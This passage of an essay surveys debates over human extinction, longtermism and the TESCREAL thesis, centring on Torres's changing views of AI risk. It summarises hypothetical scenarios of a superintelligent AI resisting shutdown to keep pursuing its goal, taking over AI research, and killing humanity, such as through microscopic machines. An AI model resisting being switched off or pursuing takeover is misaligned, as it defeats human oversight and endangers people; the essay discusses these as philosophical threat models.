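A total utilitarian who expects those lives to be happy counts the absence of all 500 trillion as a loss, which makes Parfit's second step more than 60,000 times as bad as his first. An equivalence theorist doesn't count their absence as a loss, so only the 80 million deaths matter in the second step. A better population forecast would not narrow this disagreement, because it is about whether to count these people at all.

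The result also depends on whether the 1% who survive the first war would recover. Parfit's comparison is strongest if they are certain to. If they had only an even chance, the first war would itself prevent 250 trillion future lives on average, and the two steps would be about equally bad. Longtermists therefore have reason to care about catastrophes that fall short of extinction.

If the future could hold enough people, even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction has a large expected value. On Sagan's figures, reducing the risk by one in a million is worth 500 million lives on average. Some longtermists also count digital people living in computer simulations across the universe, and put the possible total at 10^58 or more. With that total, reducing the risk by one in 10^48 would be worth 10 billion lives, more than everyone now alive. Philosophers call this kind of problem "Pascal's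 mugging", in which a tiny chance of an enormous benefit outweighs every ordinary consideration.

### Torres's own position

A newspaper profile in July 2023 presented Torres as a pro-extinctionist, though Torres said they had no wish to see or promote human extinction. In 2025, Torres wrote that they were "with some qualifications, an equivalence theorist" and not a pro-extinctionist. The two views are easy to confuse because both imply that a peaceful, voluntary extinction would not be bad, but only pro-extinctionists think it would be an improvement.

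Torres qualifies their support for equivalence views, saying only that these "seem to be the most correct". They have some sympathy with all three main arguments for pro-extinctionism: that existence is inherently bad, that the world as it is contains terrible suffering, and that humans are destroying the biosphere. Torres also has some sympathy with certain further-loss views, including one they call "humanism".

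Torres also thinks that people who knew they were the last would suffer in a way that victims of other disasters do not. They could not console each other, as people do in hard times, by saying that it is not the end of the world. Torres calls this the "no-ordinary-catastrophe thesis". It gives an equivalence theorist a reason to treat the last 1% of deaths as worse than any other 1%, as long as people know that extinction is coming.

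This may explain an apparent contradiction. In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres wrote that equivalence theorists like themselves see only a difference of degree between catastrophes that cause extinction and those that do not. A month later, in *Four Key Concepts*, Torres included among the key concepts the claim that the two differ "in kind, not just degree". Both can be true if the difference in kind is in what the last people go through. If it were instead that no later generations would exist, Torres would be defending a further-loss view.

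### The case against longtermism

Torres's first objection follows from the equivalence view. Torres argues that total utilitarians treat people as interchangeable containers of value, so trillions of people who never exist can outweigh billions who die. In 2013 Peter Singer, Nick Beckstead and Matthew Wage wrote that billions of painful deaths would be "by far, not the worst thing about human extinction". They thought the worst thing would be the absence of future generations. According to Torres, Singer has since moved away from longtermism.

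The second objection is that such reasoning could justify atrocities. If the end is paradise for trillions, Torres asks, what would longtermists refuse to do to reach it?

In *Response to Torres' The Case Against Longtermism*, a longtermist answers both objections. The first answer is that longtermism does not have to rest on total utilitarianism. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord also appeals to virtue and to obligations to the past. Longtermism does not require digital people or space settlement either, because trillions of people could live on Earth alone. Ord proposes a "Long Reflection", in which humanity would first make itself safe and then take its time to decide what to do with its future, and it might decide never to leave Earth.

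Those premises are easier to accept, but they support a weaker conclusion. A debt to past generations is a reason to keep humanity going, but not to value its survival 60,000 times as highly as the lives of everyone now on Earth. The reply that trillions of future people have interests that matter doesn't answer an equivalence theorist, who can agree that it is wrong to leave nuclear waste for people who will exist and still deny that anyone loses out by never existing.

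The same post describes the fear of atrocities as an old objection to every theory that judges acts by their consequences. Longtermists who are not utilitarians can hold that some acts are wrong whatever the benefits. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan adds a reason that even utilitarians can accept. Human reasoning is so fallible that someone who concludes that a genocide would save the world is far more likely to have made a mistake than to have found an exception. Brennan admits that people who stop short of such conclusions find it hard to name the principle that justifies stopping. Torres acknowledges that some longtermists accept moral limits, but objects that Bostrom has kept pre-emptive violence and global surveillance open as options.

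There is less evidence that longtermists have harmed anyone in this way. The clearest drawback, which came up in the discussion under *Noticing the Skulls, Longtermism Edition*, is that many effective altruists who used to work on global health and poverty, or fund that work, have turned to the long term instead. Brennan replies that the movement's large funders still support both kinds of work, and that the real dispute with Torres is about facts, such as whether AI is more dangerous than climate change.

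The facts determine which threat is largest, but the philosophy determines how much people should give up to reduce it. Brennan cites Ord's estimate of a one in a thousand chance that climate change causes human extinction. That amounts to 8 million deaths on average if we count only people alive today, and 500 billion lost lives if we include Sagan's future people. The philosophy matters less when the danger is large and near. A policy that cut the chance of everyone's death by one percentage point would save 80 million living people on average, so an equivalence theorist would have strong reason to support it.

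Brennan also criticises Torres's alternative. Torres has called for people to slow or completely halt technological innovation, and elsewhere for an end to economic growth. Through most of history, about half of all children died before they were 15, and today about 4% do. This is especially awkward for Torres, since an equivalence theorist who opposes extinction because of suffering and early death must also count the suffering and early deaths that a halt would cause.

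### The TESCREAL thesis

In 2024 Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru published a paper about what they call the TESCREAL bundle. TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropians and cosmists hope that humanity will spread through space and become, or create, new kinds of minds. Singularitarians expect superhuman AI fairly soon, and the rationalists are a community devoted to better reasoning. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page about the paper from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, Gebru and Torres trace the values behind the race to build human-level AI back to the eugenics tradition. They distinguish two waves of eugenics, according to Jaiswal's summary in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025). In the first, eugenicists tried to control who had children, and in the second, they put their hopes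 in technologies such as genetic engineering.

Brennan thinks the label captures something real. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wants to pause AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks any delay will cause deaths. Yet both assume that AI will shape the future more than almost any other technology, and that minds descended from ours should spread to the stars. A medieval peasant would likewise notice how much Republicans and Democrats have in common. But Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven views as holding them all, when plenty of effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists.

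Vilaça (2026), in *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments*, calls this the fallacy of composition, which is assuming that what is true of some members of a group is true of the whole group. He also objects to the use of "eugenics" as a label for whatever Torres opposes. He and Andrea Lavazza had argued that if human extinction were imminent and unavoidable, it would be better to create silicon-based successors than to do nothing. Torres cited their paper as exploring a sort of "digital eugenics". Vilaça is defending his own work, but he has a point, because he and Lavazza did not propose to replace anyone who could have survived.

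Torres's evidence is strongest when it concerns individuals. Truthdig's *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics* opens with Torres's discovery of a racist email that Bostrom wrote in 1996, as a 23-year-old student, and apologised for in 2023. The email is a reason to closely examine Bostrom's writing on human enhancement, but it has no bearing on whether the absence of future people is a loss.

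Torres has since turned to the conduct of the effective altruism movement, which *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (September 2026) calls "a dangerous cult". Torres's examples include the fraud of Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire whom a leading effective altruist had advised, and the purchase of an $18.5 million estate in Oxfordshire. These are reasons to distrust the movement with money and power, but someone could accept all of them and still agree with Parfit about the last 1%.

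## Where does AI fit in the two histories?

AI appears at the end of both histories. Moynihan lists it with nanotechnology and synthetic biology among the human-made dangers that followed the hydrogen bomb. Torres places it in the present existential mood, as a main source of dread alongside climate change. A mood consists of what people assume, so Torres can include AI in it without agreeing that AI will kill everyone.

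### Moynihan on AI and theology

Moynihan has written little about AI, and much less than Torres has. *X-Risk* came out two years before ChatGPT, and its conclusion is relevant to thinking machines mainly because he considers there whether intellect is meant to triumph over nature. His Kantian argument is that people should protect beings who can reason morally. Such beings need not be human, so the argument also leaves room for machine successors. If an artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI far more capable than any human in nearly every domain, understood and followed moral laws, morality would survive human extinction.

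In *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates* (February 2024), Moynihan called the risks of AI "very real" but argued that Western debates about it repeat old religious patterns. Late medieval theologians such as William of Ockham imagined a God with unlimited power over matter and mind, and distinguished what God could do from what God had chosen to do. Moynihan compares this to the distinction between an unaligned artificial superintelligence, which might do anything, and an aligned one, whose goals fit human interests. He also sees a descendant of the principle of plenitude in these debates. People once believed that the universe was already full of minds, and some people now hope to fill it with the help of aligned AI.

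The wish for humanity to make way for something better has religious precedents too. The twentieth-century Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin believed that technology was building a planetary mind, whose arrival would require the "evacuation, pure and simple, of the old mankind". Moynihan thinks some of today's accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, may say similar things mostly to get attention.

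Moynihan does not think a religious precedent for an opinion about AI proves the opinion wrong, since a historian can find a precedent for almost any opinion in two thousand years of theology. He follows the philosopher Hans Blumenberg, who denied in 1964 that progress is just a religious idea in disguise. According to Blumenberg, Christianity taught people to expect an answer to questions such as what history is for. When its answers failed, people stretched newer ideas to answer the same questions. Moynihan thinks people can stretch the idea of existential risk in the same way, and that he may have done so himself at the end of *X-Risk*. He still holds that extinction and apocalypse are different ideas, but he no longer says, as he did in 2020, that they have nothing to do with each other.

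Moynihan's advice about AI follows from his argument about option value. Some people hope that an aligned ASI will find the right answer to every moral question, and that humanity could then spread those answers across the universe. Moynihan objects that people have always had to correct their values, and that permanently tying powerful machines to today's values would end that correction. He would rather make the world "survivable rather than solved". This leaves open the hard problem that an ASI able to revise its values might also lose its concern for humans.

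### How Torres changed their mind

Torres discovered the subject around 2006 through Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*. In *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL*, Torres (2026) recalls being horrified at first that Kurzweil gave a planet like ours only a better than even chance of surviving its own technology. But Kurzweil also convinced Torres that nobody could stop that technology, so Torres embraced it. They now reject the claim that artificial superintelligence is inevitable.

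Torres defended the standard warning about AI while they belonged to the longtermist movement. In *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*, Torres (2017) answered the sceptic Michael Shermer, who had argued that AI posed no existential threat. In *The possibility and risks of artificial general intelligence*, Torres (2019) warned that if researchers built a human-level AI before learning to control it, the default outcome "could be total human annihilation".

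Torres still held this view in August 2022, after turning against longtermism. In the *Washington Post* article *How AI could accidentally extinguish humankind*, Torres (2022) argued that an ASI would probably kill people by accident. If its makers told it to bring about world peace, it might launch every nuclear weapon, since there can be no war without people. They could forbid that plan, but they could not foresee every other plan that a cleverer system might find. The ASI would also resist being switched off, because it could not achieve its goal once it was off. Torres called on researchers to slow down or pause, and on governments to make them do so if they refused. The headline of Tangermann's report on the article, *Historian Warns That AI Is Likely to Cause Human Extinction*, overstates the argument. Torres had argued only that ASI could cause extinction, and admitted that it might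 turn out to be harmless or impossible.

Ten months later, in Truthdig's *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?* (June 2023), Torres wrote that they had once found the arguments "somewhat convincing" but now saw no plausible account of how an AI could kill everyone. In the terms of their history, AI lacked a credible kill mechanism. Bostrom had suggested tiny factories all over the world that would release nerve gas or mosquito-like robots. Yudkowsky had imagined microscopic machines that spread through the air, hide in people's blood and kill everyone at the same moment.

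Defenders of these scenarios can reply that a superintelligence would invent technologies that look like magic to us. Torres answered that if anything is possible, nobody can predict the outcome, including human extinction. Defenders can also say that even a tiny chance of extinction matters because the stakes are so high, an argument Torres dismissed as Pascal's mugging.

The answer about magic works well against people who are almost certain of doom, such as Yudkowsky, who puts the chance above 95%. It works less well against Ord, who gives unaligned AI about a 1 in 10 chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century. If an ASI's behavior can't be predicted, nobody can be confident that it would be safe, which was Torres's own point in 2022. A 1 in 10 chance is also too large to be the kind of tiny probability that makes Pascal's mugging absurd.

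People can also foresee a defeat without knowing how it will happen. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a statement from Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that Go programs went in one year from never beating a professional to never losing to one. An amateur could not predict such a program's moves but could be sure that it would win. But programmers design a Go program to win, and the rules guarantee that it can, so Bensinger and colleagues also need to argue that an ASI would pursue goals of its own and that these would very likely be the wrong ones.

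By July 2025, in the paper on ASI and extinction, Torres was "quite skeptical" that ASI will kill everyone. In a footnote, Torres dismisses *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which AI systems take over AI research and produce a superintelligence within a few years. Torres considers it mostly science fiction and warns that adding details makes a story more believable but less likely to be true. For example, if a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening given the ones before it, the whole story has only about an 11% chance (0.8^10). This is a good reason to doubt that events will follow *AI 2027* exactly, but a weaker reason to doubt the danger, because many other series of events could end in the same way.

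AI systems could also take over AI research, as the scenario describes, without causing extinction. An ASI would need a reason to kill everyone and the means to do it.

### Doubting doom and opposing ASI

Torres's doubts about extinction have not weakened their opposition to building ASI. In the 2023 article they accused OpenAI of training its models on stolen work, and criticised it for hiring a company that paid Kenyan workers as little as $1.32 an hour to sort violent and abusive text. By late 2026 their main objection was to what AI companies hope to achieve. *The Media Is Failing Us* (Torres, 2026) argues that if these companies build an ASI that shares their vision of the future, our species will almost certainly die out.

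Torres also objects that a tiny minority is making the decision for everyone else. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) asserts that virtually none of the world's 8.3 billion people want an ASI to take over. Torres advocates only debate and persuasion in response. *Humor and Dread* (Torres, 2026) describes plans to found an institute against the TESCREAL ideologies with about 15 academics and activists.

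Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, combines the opposite views. In 2015, the year OpenAI began, he called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Someone who expects superhuman AI to bring paradise may accept a large risk to get it. People who dislike that paradise have reason to oppose superhuman AI even if it is perfectly controllable.

### An ASI that kills everyone and carries on

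In the 2025 paper, Torres sets these doubts aside and supposes that an AI improves itself until it thinks millions of times faster than a human brain. To the AI, a person reaching for the plug seems to take centuries. It discovers physics that no human could understand, kills everyone within a week, and then uses the atoms in their bodies for its own goals.

An equivalence theorist would judge only how humanity died out. The theorist would consider more than 8 billion early deaths very bad, but would see nothing bad in humanity disappearing over about 120 years because the ASI had persuaded everyone with good arguments to stop having children. Equivalence theorists might disagree with each other about a painless, instant death without warning, because some philosophers follow Epicurus in holding that death does not harm the person who dies.

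A further-loss theorist would object even to the peaceful version, but how much is lost depends on the ASI. If it were conscious and created trillions of happy digital minds, a total utilitarian would have to count their happiness, and might conclude that this future was better than one with humans in it. Someone who values human friendship, or the memory of past generations, could still see a terrible loss. If the ASI had no experiences and created no minds that did, the total utilitarian would also count the whole future as lost.

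Most pro-extinctionists would condemn the killing but welcome the absence of humans. Their usual reasons for welcoming it apply poorly here, because an ASI that covered the Earth with machinery would do more damage to other living things than humans have, and one that created suffering minds could make the world worse.

### Has humanity gone extinct?

Every member of *Homo sapiens* is dead in this story, yet on some definitions humanity has survived. In 2013 Bostrom defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life". The ASI comes from Earth and is intelligent, so it is part of humanity if it also counts as life. In 2021 the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill used "human" for *Homo sapiens* and any descendants with at least comparable moral status, including non-biological ones. The ASI is human in this sense only if it counts as our descendant and its moral status is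 at least comparable to ours.

Suppose that the ASI counts as both alive and our descendant. The result then depends on whether it is a worthy successor or a machine with no moral status:

| Question | Worthy successor | No moral status |
|---|---|---|
| Is this terminal extinction? | Yes | Yes |
| Is this final extinction? | No | Yes |
| Has "humanity" survived, for Bostrom? | Yes | Yes |
| Has "humanity" survived, for Greaves and MacAskill? | Yes | No |

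Two people can therefore agree that we must prevent human extinction while one of them is working to replace our species. This is Torres's most useful point about AI, because public warnings about extinction rarely define it. In May 2023 Altman and other AI leaders signed a 22-word statement that said reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Torres argued in Salon that leading figures who talk this way are not really concerned about the fate of actual humans.

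A broad definition of humanity makes it possible to count future beings who are not *Homo sapiens*, but it does not by itself make killing people alive today acceptable. Torres grants that even on Greaves and MacAskill's definition, the deaths of 8 billion people could be a horrible catastrophe, more like genocide than omnicide. For Bostrom, a mindless ASI could also be an existential catastrophe without counting as human extinction, since it might permanently destroy the potential of intelligent life.

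### Silicon Valley pro-extinctionism

Torres calls much of Silicon Valley pro-extinctionist. Unlike Benatar, the people Torres means hope humanity will have successors, often in enormous numbers. Like the Victorians who expected a better species to follow ours, these people could welcome terminal extinction (the end of our species) while dreading final extinction (its end without successors).

Some people in and around the AI industry openly accept or welcome the idea of AI succeeding humanity. Torres (2026), in *The Profoundly Dangerous Intersection of AI Welfare and Utilitarian Ethics*, cites the Google co-founder Larry Page, who called digital life the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. Michael Druggan, an employee of Elon Musk's company xAI, wrote that if a worthy artificial superintelligence wanted the atoms in our bodies for data centres, we should accept that fate.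 Musk fired Druggan. In June 2025 the market researcher Daniel Faggella held a symposium called "Worthy Successor" in a San Francisco mansion.

Journalists call this view AI successionism. In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) objects that the name covers only people who want separate, autonomous AIs to take over. Many others want to merge with machines, for example by uploading their minds to computers, so that transformed versions of themselves would rule the future. Altman has said that merging is the only way for "us" to survive artificial superintelligence, and has signed up with a company to have his brain preserved for uploading.

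Torres (2025), in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, uses "digital eugenics" for both replacement by AI and uploading, because each would eliminate biological humans. Torres also doubts that anyone could survive being uploaded. A computer could run two copies of the same mind and delete one, and if both copies were you, you would be alive and dead at once. If Torres is right, people who hoped to merge with machines would die and leave copies behind, so merging would be another kind of replacement. This does not settle the matter, since Parfit argued that survival can matter less than people think, and that a future person who is closely continuous with you may give you most of what you want from survival.

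The larger dispute is about what would happen to people who declined to become posthuman. Torres distinguishes the replacement view, that posthumans should take the place of our species, from the coexistence view, that humans could live on beside them. Torres thinks coexistence is so implausible that its supporters are in effect working towards extinction. On Torres's account, humans would no longer be useful and would use up resources that posthumans could put to other purposes. Torres also warns that extinction could happen gradually, if companies persuaded governments that AIs have moral standing and then used the interests of trillions of AIs as a reason to put human needs second.

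This argument closely resembles the one Torres rejects when Yudkowsky makes it. In both, a more powerful being has no use for humans and wants the resources they use. Torres could correctly reply that gradual displacement needs no exotic weapon, but posthumans would still need a reason to let humans die out. An ASI successfully designed to protect people would have a reason to keep them alive.

In *AI Safety, Explained*, Torres (2026) argues that an "aligned" ASI traditionally meant one that creates a posthuman utopia. Yudkowsky and other early researchers wanted to ensure that ASI did not cause an existential catastrophe, and Torres reads Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe as including any failure to reach such a utopia. This may describe what the founders of the field hoped for, but someone can work on making AIs follow human instructions without sharing that hope. Torres limits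 the claim to the field's aims "as traditionally conceived".

### How the people Torres describes see themselves

Torres concedes that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, would probably never say publicly that our species should die out. Amodei has written that uploaded minds might someday help humanity transcend its physical limits, but also carry risks. The investor Peter Thiel hesitated at length when an interviewer asked him whether the human race should survive, then said "Yes". He added that he wanted people to transform themselves radically, but would rather keep his body than become a computer program.

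Musk is harder to place. In October 2026 he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Many readers concluded that he wanted AI to replace humanity. The metaphor clearly implies that humans would hand over control, but not that they would die out, because a bootloader stays on the computer afterwards.

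The blogger Scott Alexander has come closer to defending the whole project. In an open letter to the psychologist Steven Pinker, he proposed giving scientists the time and resources to solve alignment before anyone builds ASI. He wrote that banning it forever would condemn humanity to "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". Torres takes this as evidence of pro-extinctionism. Yet by Torres's own account, Alexander hopes for an ASI that would transform only "those who want to be transformed". Alexander could be wrong about what would happen to everyone else, but that wouldn't mean he wants them to disappear.

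Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares say they are trying to prevent extinction. With Bensinger and colleagues, they argue that the expected result of building ASI with anything like today's methods is human extinction, and that governments can avert this with a sufficiently aggressive response. *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* (Soares 2026) calls for immediate action. According to Truthdig's summary of an October 2025 article on Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Torres accuses the pair of hiding a "radical transhumanist agenda" behind concern about safety. Torres quotes Yudkowsky wondering aloud whether humans are "kind of too sad in some ways" to keep around, which is better evidence that he has such an agenda than that he hides it. Torres also opposes building ASI now, and Yudkowsky's hopes for the distant future are not a reason to reject his case against it, though they may be a good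 reason not to let him design that future.
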